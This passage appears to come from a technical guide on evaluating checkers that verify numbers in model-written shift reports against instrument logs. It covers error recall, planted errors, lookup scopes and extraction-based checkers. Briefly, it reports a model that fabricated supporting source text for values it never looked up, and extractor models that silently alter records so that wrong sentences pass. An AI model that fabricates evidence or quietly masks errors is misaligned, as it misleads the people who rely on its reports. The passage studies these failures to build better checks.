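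This may be partly because the crowdworkers rushed. They spent about two minutes on a 118-word text, while Thomson and Reiter estimated 25 minutes for a 289-word story, nearly five times as long per word.

But the task is hard even for experts. When Kasner and colleagues all marked the same 12 texts, their average agreement was only 0.444 by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when two people mark exactly the same words. Asking a narrower question seems to help. In the 2026 rerun of the five-domain test, Song and colleagues' three annotators agreed well on which facts contradicted the data (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but poorly on which statements were misleading or impossible to check. Checking whether a number matches the log is closer to finding contradictions.

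Kasner and colleagues suggest letting a model mark the text first and having people correct its marks. This saves time, though an annotator may look less carefully at sentences the model left unmarked. The model should also differ from any verifier under test, because a verifier will do well on a test set that contains only the errors it can find.

### Errors that drop out of the count

Recall can also look too high because the hardest errors never reach the denominator.

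In a test on financial text, the detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) caught 98.9% of overt errors, the first of the paper's three categories, and 54.3% of errors in the third. Both figures exclude cases on which the two annotators disagreed, 8 in the first category and 40 in the third. Cases that people disagree on are likely to be hard for a program too, so recall on all the errors was probably lower. It would be better to have a third annotator settle disputed cases, or to report recall with and without them.

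A check may also fail to give a usable answer. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) describes a language model that gave readable answers for only 175 of 717 altered claims. It judged 73.71% of those 175 correctly, but its score fell to 17.99% when the researchers counted the other 542 claims as mistakes. An error that gets no verdict should count as missed, because it reaches the reader unless the system holds the report back.

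The same problem is worse when people review only what a checker has flagged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flags found 284 real errors, 235 mistakes by the verifier and 87 mismatches between sources or versions of a guideline. Precision was therefore 47%, but recall can't be calculated because nobody looked for errors in the text that the verifier had passed. Reviewing past flags is an easy way to learn how often they are wrong, but to measure recall, someone also has to read a random sample of the reports that weren't flagged.

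### Planting errors on purpose

A faster way to get labelled errors is to insert them into a correct report. A program changes "pump A" to "pump B", "14:00" to "13:00" or "bar" to "kPa" and records each change as a label, so nobody has to label these errors by hand.

The program can also alter the data instead of the text. *SciClaimEval* (2026) did this by changing cells and swapping rows or columns in the tables behind claims from scientific papers. Altering the data can reproduce the misattribution that occurs when a model reads the wrong row, while keeping the model's wording. For example, if a correct report puts pump A's bearing at 71.4 °C, up 3.4 °C, swapping the two bearing rows in the log makes both numbers wrong.

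Planted errors still need checking, because a change can leave a statement true. If two pumps both read 6.0 bar, for example, a statement giving one pump's reading stays true when the names are swapped. In *AtomCite*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in page citations, mostly by crediting true claims to the wrong page. They discarded 72 of 1,000 test items after a search of the documents showed that the supposedly wrong page also supported the claim, or that the evidence appeared twice.

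Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), checkers caught 71 to 98% of planted errors in percentages but only 49 to 86% of those in dollar amounts. The paper's explanation is that, without the true figures, a large company's accounts look plausible even when an amount is off by 12.8%. Measured recall therefore depends partly on which errors are planted. For example, a checker without any data could easily catch a bearing temperature of 714 °C but would have difficulty catching one of 64.9 °C copied from the pump next to it.

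Most real errors seem to be of the harder kind. In the cardiology study, 42% of the audited answers with real errors had a wrong numeric threshold, and most errors were near misses, such as a slightly shifted cut-off. A program that replaces readings with random numbers would produce few near misses.

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, compared detection of planted and real errors in Japanese newspaper articles. They planted errors by rule, for example by replacing a number with a random one of the same length, and had GPT-5.4 mark the wrong words. Its F1 score was 52.0% on the planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real ones taken from the newspaper's published corrections. Those real errors are probably harder to detect than average, because editors had already missed them. The model also had no source data to compare with, so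 the gap could be much smaller for a check with access to a log, though not necessarily zero.

A test set can also have the wrong mix of errors. In that newspaper's corrections, 26 of the 79 number errors were a wrong unit, a wrong period or a wrong number of digits. Iwamoto and colleagues found almost none of these among 620 false answers from two collections of model errors. One of the collections contains deliberately induced errors, and both contain answers to questions rather than reports, so this is weak evidence about shift reports. Still, a test set in which a third of the errors are wrong units may mostly test for a mistake that models seldom make. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) reported a similar mismatch between planted errors and those of the summarization models of its day. A mismatch can also do harm in training. For example, in *When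 LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on planted table errors, and it got worse on some unfamiliar data.

Bad labels can also create an apparent gap between planted and real errors. Qian and colleagues collected 2,468 citations that a program had labelled as natural errors. Checkers caught 70 to 90% of these, compared with 92 to 97% of the planted errors. Two annotators then reviewed every case where a checker disagreed with the label and found that 450 of the "errors" were correct citations. With the corrected labels, the researchers' own system caught 97 to 99% of the natural errors. The corrections also changed which system looked best. A version that read only the extracted text had seemed better than the one that also saw the page images, but it was flagging nearly half of the correct citations, and many of those flags had counted as successes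 under the faulty labels.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measured how well planted errors cover real ones. The researchers took worked solutions in which a model had gone wrong, generated 10,000 artificial mistakes at the same step, and found the real mistake among them in 95 to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A plant could do the same on a small scale by collecting a few dozen real errors and checking how many its error-planting program could have produced. For example, a program that only swaps existing readings would never produce the vibration figure for pump B.

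Natural and planted errors work best together. A small set of natural errors shows which mistakes the model makes and how often, and the program then plants more of the same kinds in similar proportions. Recall should be reported separately for the two sets, because a large planted set would otherwise hide poor recall on the natural errors.

### How many errors are enough

Suppose a check catches every error in the test set. Its true recall could still be below 100%, since a small set may happen to contain none of the errors it would miss. If the true recall is *r*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent errors is *rⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above *r*, the test needs enough errors to bring this chance below 5%:

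*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*r*).

For a recall of 95% this gives 59 errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. For 99% it gives 299. If the check misses one or two errors, the test needs more of them to support the same claim:

| Recall to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The same reasoning applies to checks on the labels. Qian and colleagues inspected 50 labels that no checker had disputed and found no mistakes, but their 95% interval for the share of wrong labels still reached about 7%.

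The number of reports needed depends on how often the model makes errors. The basketball systems made almost nine number errors per story, so seven stories would supply 59. GPT-4.1's weather forecasts had 0.76 errors per text, so finding 59 errors would take 78 texts and finding 299 would take nearly 400. At Thomson and Reiter's target of 0.1 errors per story, finding 59 errors would take 590 stories, which would cost about $18,000 to label. At their clinical limit, it would take 59,000 reports.

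The fewer errors a model makes on its own, the less practical it is to test a check on those errors alone. The test set can also include planted errors, or errors made by a weaker model writing from the same logs, though the weaker model's errors may differ in kind from the stronger model's.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors from the same misreading are not. If a model reads the wrong row and writes five wrong numbers, a check that catches one will probably catch the others, so the five provide little more evidence than one. The count for the table should therefore be the number of separate mistakes, which the shared tags supply, and the mistakes should preferably come from different reports.

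A test set of 59 errors also gives little information about any one kind of error. If six of the 59 are readings from the wrong hour and the check catches all six, that shows only that its recall for that kind is above 61%. Showing 95% recall for each of wrong channels, wrong times, wrong units and invented numbers would take 59 errors of each kind, or 236 in all, with no misses. If the developers adjust the check after seeing which errors it missed, they need a new test set for the next measurement, because the old one no longer shows how well the check handles unseen errors.

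## Looking numbers up in the source, and the problem of coincidental matches

The simplest check is to search the source for each number in the report. This lookup takes almost no compute and needs no model. *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, scores them partly by searching for their numbers in all the sources they cite. How many errors a lookup catches depends mostly on its scope, the part of the source it searches.

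A lookup has four steps:

1. Find every number in the text, in digits or in words, with its sign and unit.
2. Set aside the numbers that measure nothing, such as equipment tags and times of day.
3. Convert the numbers in the text and in the source to one format.
4. Search the chosen scope for a value within a set tolerance, and flag the number if there is none.

### Formats and tolerances

Skipping the third step causes false alarms. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested a check on explanations of credit-card recommendations. Each number the model declared had to match an allowed string exactly, so 2400.0 failed if the list had 2400.00. The check counted 388 number errors in 150 explanations by GPT-4o-mini, but an unknown share of these were only differences in format.

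A plain text search treats a rounded value as missing. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses such a search on purpose, to test whether models copy numbers exactly. In a report check, a text search would also let errors through, because "6.2" occurs inside "16.2". The program should therefore read the figures in both the report and the source as numbers, which takes some knowledge of local conventions. For example, "1,250" means 1250 in English but 1.25 in German. The comparison in *Beyond Top-K* (2026) also has to handle Indian digit grouping, negative amounts in brackets, and amounts in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million).

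Units need the same treatment. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts solar-cell measurements from papers, searches each paper for the extracted values and deletes any it can't find. An efficiency of 21.3% passes if the paper contains 21.30, 21% or 0.213, and a voltage of 0.548 V passes if it contains 548, the value in millivolts. Each extra form makes it easier for a wrong value to pass. An invented 20.8%, for example, would also round to 21%. For instrument data, converting each stated number once, using the unit in the text, is safer. "6.2 kPa" then becomes 0.062 bar and correctly fails.

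Published tolerances differ by a factor of hundreds. FinGPT's *XBRL Validation Pipeline*, a tool for checking figures against company filings, accepts a difference of 0.01% of the true value or 0.005, whichever is larger. *Beyond Top-K* allows 0.5%. *PlotPick* (2026), a paper on software that reads numbers off charts, allows 5% and warns that a true value of 20.0 then matches anything from 19.0 to 21.0. Percentage tolerances are a poor choice for Celsius temperatures because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A 5% tolerance allows an error of 0.1 °C at 2 °C and 10 °C at 200 °C.

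*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that suits instrument reports better. A source value matches if it is within half a unit of the last digit given in the report. By this rule, 64.9 °C supports "65 °C" but not "64 °C", and a number reported with more digits has to be closer to the reading.

Small whole numbers are a problem for any lookup because they are so common. Gupta's check always accepts 0, 1, 2 and 3, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues leave out all whole numbers and any number with only one significant digit. Neither check would flag a report that lists three tripped pumps when only one had tripped.

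The source also has to exclude anything the model wrote. While developing a program to check papers written by AI agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that it had indexed rendered copies of those papers as evidence. The equivalent mistake in a plant would be to search a folder that contains earlier shift reports, because a wrong number in Tuesday's report could then be accepted if Monday's report contained the same error.

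### Three scopes for the pump report

Of the four measurements in the pump report, only the combined flow of 810 m³/h is correct. The table shows what a lookup flags at each of three scopes, starting with the digit search from the first section.

| Scope | Numbers flagged | Errors caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings, ignoring units | 3.4, 810 | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| All readings in the same unit | 3.4, 6.2, 810 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
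| Readings of the named channel | 71.4, 3.4, 6.2, 810 | 3 of 3 | 75% |

Comparing units alone catches the vibration figure, because the log has no readings in mm/s. Catching the 71.4 °C figure requires limiting the search to pump B's bearing, whose only readings are 64.1 °C and 64.9 °C.

A lookup over all readings cannot catch a reading that the report attributes to the wrong pump or hour. The value is in the source, so changing the tolerance doesn't help. The 3.4 °C is also misattributed, but the lookup flags it only because it is a difference and doesn't appear in the log. The lookup would flag a correct difference too.

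Developers in other fields have run into this limit. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a system that makes the model quote the passage containing each figure, then searches the source for the quotation. The system also checks the name of the metric, because a model can attach a real number to a made-up metric. Searching for the quotation matters too. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a model that gave correct values for electronic components without opening the datasheets and fabricated source text to go with them, so a lookup of the values alone would have passed every answer.

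Limiting the search to the named channel still misses readings reported for the wrong time. "Pump A's flow was 415 m³/h at 14:00" passes because 415 is that pump's reading for 13:00. Limiting the search to the stated hour as well leaves a single reading to compare with, but the program must then work out from the sentence which channel and hour the number belongs to. The extraction-based checkers in the next section do this. No search, however limited, can check the 810, which has to be recalculated.

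### The chance of a coincidental match

An invented number should fail a lookup, but it may happen to equal some reading. The chance of this is easy to estimate. Suppose a log has *n* readings, spread evenly and independently over *V* values that the instruments can display, and each reading matches *k* of those values within the tolerance. Ignoring the ends of the scale, an invented number picked at random from the *V* values matches at least one reading with probability

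*P* = 1 − (1 − *k*/*V*)ⁿ.

For example, 40 channels with hourly readings produce 960 readings in a day. If the scale runs from 0.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, each reading has 1,001 possible values. With exact matching, each reading matches one value, so *k* is 1 and *P*, the probability of a coincidental match, is 1 − (1000/1001)⁹⁶⁰, or about 62%. With a tolerance of ±0.5, each reading matches 11 values, so *k* is 11.

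| Scope | Exact match | Within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 960 readings | 62% | more than 99.9% |
| One channel's 24 readings | 2% | 23% |
| One channel at one hour | 0.1% | 1% |

A lookup over the whole log would miss most invented numbers even with exact matching, and nearly all of them with a seemingly small tolerance. Searching only one channel cuts the chance of a coincidental match to about a twenty-sixth, but adding the tolerance cancels most of that reduction.

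Coincidental matches are more likely than this in real logs, because neither readings nor invented numbers are spread evenly. A bearing may stay between 66.0 and 72.0 °C all day, a range of 61 possible values, and a model that invents a temperature for it will probably pick one that looks normal. If both the readings and the invented number fall evenly within that range, the chance of an exact match with one of the channel's 24 readings is 33% instead of 2%. Accepting matches within ±0.5 °C raises the chance to about 99%. Ten similar bearings in the same range provide 240 readings, and the chance of an exact match with at least one of them is 98%.

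Only the hour makes much difference here. An invented value exactly matches a single reading in that range 1.6% of the time, and falls within ±0.5 of it about 17% of the time. An invented value that close to the true reading may do little harm, but one that matches a reading from ten hours earlier could hide a rising temperature.

### The FinanceBench answers

The largest measured effect of scope comes from finance. FinanceBench is a set of questions about public companies' filings, each with a correct answer and supporting evidence. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, in *FINANCEBENCH* (2023), tested 16 model configurations on it, including some based on GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2. The public release covers 150 questions and includes human labels for all 2,400 answers, of which 1,135 were labeled correct, 528 incorrect and 737 refusals.

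Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026) used those labels to test lookup on the 1,617 answers that contained a figure, of which 31.2% were wrong. One version of the program flagged an answer if its figure was missing from the page cited as evidence, and the other searched the whole filing.

| | Cited page | Whole filing |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct numbers in scope (median) | 69 | 1,270 |
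| Answers flagged | 39.5% | 4.1% |
| Error recall | 57.4% | 3.6% |
| Precision | 45.5% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the answers not flagged | 78.0% | 68.6% |

The whole-filing search did not help find errors. Its precision was below the base error rate of 31.2%. At these rates, it flagged about 66 answers, of which 18 were wrong, while 66 answers chosen at random would have included about 21 wrong ones. That difference could easily be chance, but nothing suggests that flagged answers were more likely to be wrong than the rest. Removing them left accuracy at 68.6%, compared with 68.8% with no check.

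The cited-page search did much better, but it also flagged about 31% of the correct answers, mainly because many correct answers are calculated. For 32 of the 51 questions with numeric answers, the answer, such as the average number of days a company takes to pay its suppliers, doesn't appear in the cited evidence. Recall on those 51 questions was 72.5%. It was lower over the full set partly because the human labellers accepted an answer with a wrong figure if its overall judgement was right, so some flags on wrong figures counted as false alarms.

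Precision was lower for the more accurate models, as the formula in the first section predicts. It was 93% for a configuration with 78% of its answers wrong, and 21% for one with 11% wrong. These models date from 2023, so a plant that runs the same check on a current model should expect precision of about 21% or lower.

The 57.4% also depends on the benchmark supplying the cited page, which is its evidence for the correct answer. A working system may have only a page that the model chose. Tesseract Academy recommends limiting the search to the passage the system retrieved, but if the system retrieved the wrong page, a wrong number copied from it would pass. In instrument reports, the sentence usually names the channel and the hour, so a checker can use the claim itself to limit the search, although no study has measured how well this works on plant data.

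Tesseract Academy also found faults in the benchmark that would cause lookup errors. The release numbers its pages from 0, so a program that treats them as ordinary page numbers opens the wrong page every time. A lookup in a log can be off by one in the same way if one system labels an hourly average by the start of the hour and another by the end. The release also stores the correct answers in two places, and for 15 of the 51 numeric questions the two differ by a factor of 100, because one gives a percentage, such as 1.9%, and the other a ratio, 0.019.

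### Excusing numbers that arithmetic can reach

Because so many false alarms came from calculated figures, Tesseract Academy tried withdrawing the flag if simple arithmetic on the cited numbers could produce the figure. This rule removed the flags from 629 of the 638 flagged answers, and recall fell from 57.4% to 0.4%.

The rule failed because simple arithmetic on a page's numbers can produce almost any value. The 69 numbers on a typical page form 2,346 pairs, and trying a sum, a difference, a product and two ratios for each pair gives nearly 12,000 results. Even the twelve pump readings are enough for the rule to accept an invented value. "Pump A's bearing stood at 73.9 °C" has no basis in the log, but 73.9 is the sum of that pump's bearing temperature at 13:00 (68.0) and the other pump's pressure (5.9). The rule would also accept the 3.4 °C attributed to the wrong pump.

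Tesseract Academy calls the rule "anti-informative" because 45.8% of the answers it excused were wrong, compared with 22.2% of the rest. But there were only nine other answers, two of them wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence. The loss of recall is reason enough to reject the rule. Checking a derived number properly means first deciding which calculation the sentence describes, then doing the arithmetic.

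A different check flagged answers in which the model wrote out a calculation that didn't give the stated result. It was right 91% of the time but caught only 4% of the errors. Two checks for mistakes of scale, such as a ratio given in place of a percentage, flagged almost nothing and caught no errors.

Tesseract Academy is the trading name of Kampakis and Co Ltd, a British consultancy that sells AI governance services. The company describes the study's code as public, and says on its page *Financial services and insurance* that an open repository reproduces every figure in its research there. It names no repository in either place, and a search in December 2026 found none. The published rates agree with one another, but they will lack independent confirmation until someone else repeats the test. Two studies from October 2026 found the same weakness in other kinds of text.

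### Research papers and disaster reports

Tesseract Academy blames coincidence for the poor result on whole filings, but it didn't separate coincidence from misattribution. A model that reads the wrong line of the right filing also gives a number that is in the filing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did separate them. They studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and used the agents' output files as the source. Annotators traced 211 reported results and found 53 without support. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run, and the other 6 had no source in the files.

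A lookup over all the files flagged 3 of the 53 errors, a recall of 6%. Most of the errors it missed were misattributions, which it could not have caught. But at least three of the six numbers with no source must also have matched something in the files by coincidence. In one case, a paper reported an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the entry that best fitted the sentence was a configuration setting.

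To narrow the scope without interpreting each sentence, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the words around a number with the words that label each matching entry. If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* the set in the label, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|),

and a number passes if some matching entry scores at least 0.12. This version, which also ignores bulk data, caught 45 of the 53 errors, or 85%, but failed to confirm 63 of the 158 correct numbers. The researchers therefore treat an unconfirmed number as one for a person to review, not as an error.

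Word overlap would probably work less well on a plant log, because the labels of parallel machines are almost identical. "Pump B's bearing stood at 71.4 °C" shares two words, "pump" and "bearing", with the label "Pump A bearing temperature". If *C* is "pump, B, bearing, stood", the score is 2/√(6 × 4), or 0.41, so a Pump A reading attributed to Pump B passes easily. The check needs to match the exact equipment name, which is possible because the plant has a list of them.

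The other study shows that the meaning of a match depends heavily on where the text came from. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) had language models write situation reports on disasters from social media posts, then searched each day's posts for the numbers in those reports and in official reports on the same events. For the three main events, the search found 85 to 90% of the numbers in the model-written reports and 14 to 20% of those in the official ones.

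Kumar inspected 25 matches from model-written reports and 25 from official reports by hand. Although the search was the same for both, 24 of the matches from model-written reports referred to the same fact as the post, compared with only 4 from official reports. Probably, the models had taken their numbers from the posts, while the officials had other sources and most of their matches were accidents. A match is therefore strong evidence only when the number probably came from the source anyway, which is not the case for an invented number. Kumar also inspected 50 official numbers that the search had failed to find, and 5 of them were in the posts.

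A plant can measure its own rate of coincidental matches without labelling anything, by adapting another test from Alfaqeeh and colleagues. They changed each number in the papers by seven units in its last digit, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, and looked up the results. 88% of these deliberately wrong values matched something in the files, and 19% still passed when the word-overlap score was used. For a shift report, the change must be larger than the tolerance. Running the test once for each scope shows how many invented numbers close to real readings would pass.

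## Extraction-based checkers: turning sentences back into records

An extraction-based checker turns each statement into a record of the number and the channel and hour it belongs to, then uses rules to compare that record with the log. For example, "At 14:00 pump B's bearing stood at 71.4 °C" fails because the log has 64.9 °C for that channel and hour, even though 71.4 appears elsewhere in the log.

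These checkers mostly go wrong when extracting the record from the sentence, since comparing two records is easy. The best-known checker missed about two thirds of the wrong numbers in its only direct test.

### Pairing names with numbers

Wiseman and colleagues described this method in 2017 for basketball stories. Their program finds every number in a sentence, including those written as words, and finds every player, team and city by matching words against the game's data. It then pairs each name with each number and predicts which of 39 types of statistic connects them, or "none". For example, it might pair "Miami Heat" with 95, predict "points", and produce the record (Miami Heat, points, 95).

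The program then looks for that record in the data. If *R* is the set of records extracted from the text and *S* is the set in the source, the score is

relation-generation precision = |*R* ∩ *S*| / |*R*|.

Wiseman and colleagues designed this score to compare text generators, but it can also help find errors, because every record in *R* that is missing from *S* is a possible error.

Nobody labelled the training data by hand. If a name and a number in one sentence of a journalist's story match a record of that game, the record's type becomes the pair's label. Pairs without a match get "none". Some pairs match several records. In the paper's example game, Rodney McGruder had five assists and five rebounds, so "McGruder" and "five" fit both types. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, therefore sums the probabilities of all the types that fit:

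loss = − Σ log [ Σ *p*(*t* | *e*, *m*) ].

The outer sum covers all pairs of a name *e* and a number *m*, and the inner sum covers the types *t* that fit the pair. If the model gives rebounds a probability of 0.7 and assists 0.1, McGruder's pair adds −log 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss. The loss is the same however the model splits that 0.8 between the two types. The model learns which words go with which statistic from pairs that fit only one type.

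### Three percentages that measure different things

The extractor was over 90% accurate on stories it had not seen, and it recovered about 60% of the relations in them that the records support. Journalists wrote these stories, so most of the numbers are presumably right. An extractor could therefore do well on both measures and still be poor at catching errors.

In 2020, Thomson and Reiter measured error recall on their 21 generated stories, in which people had marked the errors. They retrained the extractor with added relations, such as the day of the game and each team's next opponent.

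| Measure | Kind of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the extractor | Written by journalists | over 90% |
| Supported relations recovered | Written by journalists | about 60% |
| Number errors caught | Written by models | 34.3% |
| Name errors caught | Written by models | 38.8% |

Precision was 57.1% for number errors and 75.5% for name errors, so more than two in five number flags were false alarms. The extractor can't flag wrong words or misleading context. Overall, it caught about a quarter of the 418 errors.

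Papers at the time reported scores above 90% on the relation-generation metric. Thomson and Reiter cite one by Rebuffel and colleagues, whose system made 15 errors per story in Thomson and Reiter's test, six of them in numbers. A system can score high despite that many errors because the metric covers only the records the program extracts, so a wrong statement that produces no record doesn't lower the score.

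The metric is more useful for comparing systems. Wiseman and colleagues also had people count the supported and contradicted facts in sentences from four versions of their generator. People found that 42%, 56%, 68% and 67% of the facts were supported, while the metric gave 48%, 58%, 61% and 69%. The two measures agree fairly well on which versions were worst, but this doesn't help someone check whether a particular number is wrong.

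### Errors with no record to match

Many of the errors the extractor missed concerned facts that the data do not contain in the same form. One story had the Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone", but the data list points only by quarter and for the whole game. Another credited a player with 37 points over two games, when the true total was 33 and the data covered only one of the games. The stories also often misused "double-double", a term that means reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics but contains no number to extract.

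The training method probably makes this worse. Journalists also report half-time scores, but those scores match no record, so they are usually labeled "none" in training. The extractor can then learn to ignore half-time scores, including invented ones. Wang (2019) notes in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that invented facts can escape penalty this way. About 40% of the content in the journalists' stories could not be matched to the data.

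To fix this, Wang added records for common totals and differences, such as points per half and points by bench players, which raised the number of record types from 39 to 61. A half-time score can then be checked with a simple lookup. Wang also replaced the trained extractor with hand-written rules, which found an estimated 95% of the true records with 98% precision. Even so, 26% of the numbers in the stories matched no record. In a sample of 30 stories, the largest group of unmatched statements concerned history, such as recent averages and career highs.

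A shift report has similar statements, such as "the highest reading this week", which a log of one shift can't confirm. A plant can precompute the totals and averages its reports usually contain and supply longer histories where needed. The checker should also first list every number in the text, then report any that end up without a record. Readers would then see the unexplained numbers, which the relation-generation score leaves out.

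### Language models as extractors

In newer designs, a language model interprets the text and ordinary code does the comparison. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) tests this approach on clinical-trial tables, where different studies may use different labels for the same thing. For a plant, the model would receive the report and a list of channels, and return a five-field record for each number: channel, quantity, time, value and unit. The quantity field records whether the number is a reading, a change, a sum or something else.

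In the largest recent test of record-by-record checking, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (November 2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues checked 1,440 memos that four AI agents had written from company filings. A program wrote a record for each claim, and a rule-based checker then searched for evidence with the same company, period, metric, accounting basis and unit. The next step depended on the type of claim. For example, the checker looked up a current value but recalculated a change.

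| Verdict | Share of 77,272 claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 43.8% |
| Partially verified | 35.0% |
| Not applicable | 12.4% |
| Unverified | 7.4% |
| Refuted | 1.4% |

Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 refutations, a precision of 94%. Precision was high partly because the checker refuted a claim only if properly matched evidence contradicted it. Another 42% of claims were only partly verified or not verified at all, and some of those were probably wrong too. The paper also describes an audit of the verified claims, but it prints placeholders such as "[X1]" instead of the results, so it gives no error recall.

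Of the 402 refuted claims by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 132 were false statements that the filings did not disclose a figure. If a report template allows "no reading", as advised earlier, the plant's checker should therefore also turn that entry into a record and confirm that the log has a gap there.

### How often extraction goes wrong

Luo and colleagues audited 500 of their extracted records. All preserved the memo's meaning, 96% had the right boundaries and 91% had the right claim type. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of a language model to extract records of entity, attribute, value and time from hospital summaries. Clinicians judged 95.8% of the records correct, but only 91.5% matched the reference in every field. Common faults included values attached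 to the wrong attribute and missing times.

Longer documents produce more mistakes. In *ExtractBench* (2026), six models returned valid JSON in only 51% of attempts, and 72.9% of the fields in the valid outputs were correct. No attempt on company filings with 369 fields gave valid output. The 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) nearly always produced valid JSON, but their values were much less reliable. GPT-5.4 got 79.8% of values right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 77.9%. A short shift report with a fixed channel list should be easier to extract from, but these results show that a well-formed record can easily contain wrong values.

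Extractors also miss claims. Human reviewers of *VeriFastScore* (2025), a checker for long answers, found no invented claims among those it extracted, but it had missed claims in about 29% of the cases they examined. In half of those cases, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. *Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract facts from badminton reports, with 93.9% precision and 76.6% recall compared with human annotation.

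Facts that are missing from the data, such as an invented vibration reading, may be especially hard to extract. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, prompted GPT-5.1 to list the differences between short texts and their data. The model's F1 score was 78.1% for facts that the text misstated but only 18.0% for facts in the text that had no counterpart in the data. Scoring may explain part of that gap, because the model had to word the extra facts itself and may have worded them differently from the reference.

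Extraction mistakes reduce a checker's recall mainly when the extractor omits a wrong number or accidentally attributes it to its true source. Most other mistakes reduce precision, because a misread correct number usually disagrees with the log and causes a false alarm. A misread wrong number usually still disagrees with the log, so the checker flags it anyway.

Extraction mistakes can make most of a checker's flags false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 numbers are wrong and 8.5% of extracted records contain a mistake, as with Zeba and colleagues' rules. If all those mistakes cause mismatches, the checker raises about 81 false alarms among the 950 correct numbers. Even if it caught all 50 errors, its precision would be only 38%. Extracting each flagged number a second time could remove many false alarms, but repeating the extraction until a record matches the log will let real errors through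 too.

### The pump report as records

The example report says: "At 14:00 pump B's bearing stood at 71.4 °C, up 3.4 °C in an hour, with vibration at 6.2 mm/s. Combined flow was 810 m³/h." A correct extraction gives four records.

| Channel | Quantity | Time | Stated value | Value from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump B bearing temperature | Reading | 14:00 | 71.4 °C | 64.9 °C |
| Pump B bearing temperature | Change | 13:00 to 14:00 | 3.4 °C | 0.8 °C |
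| Pump B vibration | Reading | 14:00 | 6.2 mm/s | No such channel |
| Pump A flow and pump B flow | Sum | 14:00 | 810 m³/h | 810 m³/h |

The checker flags the three wrong numbers and passes the correct one, which none of the lookups in the previous section did. But the extractor had to fill in details that the report leaves implicit. The vibration clause doesn't name a pump, and the sentence about flow names neither a pump nor a time. Wiseman and colleagues' program would not have checked the 810, because it pairs names and numbers only when they appear in the same sentence.

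Pronouns are riskier. Suppose the model had written: "At 14:00 pump B's pressure had slipped to 5.8 bar, while pump A's was up at 6.2 bar. Its bearing stood at 71.4 °C." Wang links a singular pronoun to the most recently mentioned player. Under the same rule, "its" refers to pump A, and the checker accepts 71.4 °C. But a crew that takes "its" to mean pump B, the first pump mentioned, will go to the wrong machine. If the extractor chooses pump B when the text meant pump A, it flags a correct number instead. That mistake is the better one to risk, because someone can clear it up by checking the log for a minute.

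Some extractors try to detect such cases. Claimify, the system in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), identifies sentences that have several plausible meanings even in context. A plant checker could more simply test the number against each pump that "its" might refer to. If one interpretation passes and another fails, a person should look at the sentence. It would be easier still to tell the report-writing model to name the pump every time, and to have a program reject any sentence that gives a reading without naming the equipment.

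### Extractors that correct the text

A language model that can see the log while it extracts may correct an error without reporting it. Given "pump B's bearing stood at 71.4 °C", it might write "pump A" in the channel field, because the log has 71.4 for pump A. Or it might keep pump B and change the value to 64.9, which is pump B's logged temperature. Either record matches the log, so the checker passes the incorrect sentence, and the crew will go to the wrong pump.

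The design of Chiang and colleagues' extractor encourages this. Its prompt lists every relation from the match tables and tells the model to return no others. A model that always followed this instruction could never return a wrong number, and in the validation against human annotation, every record it extracted matched the tables. On badminton reports written by models, the relation-generation scores ranged from 79% to 96%, so the extractor evidently sometimes returned relations that weren't in the prompt. The scores don't show how many wrong numbers it left out or corrected.

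No study here measured how often an extractor corrects numbers in this way, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, models were only slightly less faithful when putting false facts into sentences than when putting true ones. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested how models transcribe images of text containing deliberate misspellings and scrambled words. Telling two small models to copy everything exactly reduced the extra transcription errors by roughly 30 to 50%. A similar instruction to an extractor may help but is unlikely to be enough.

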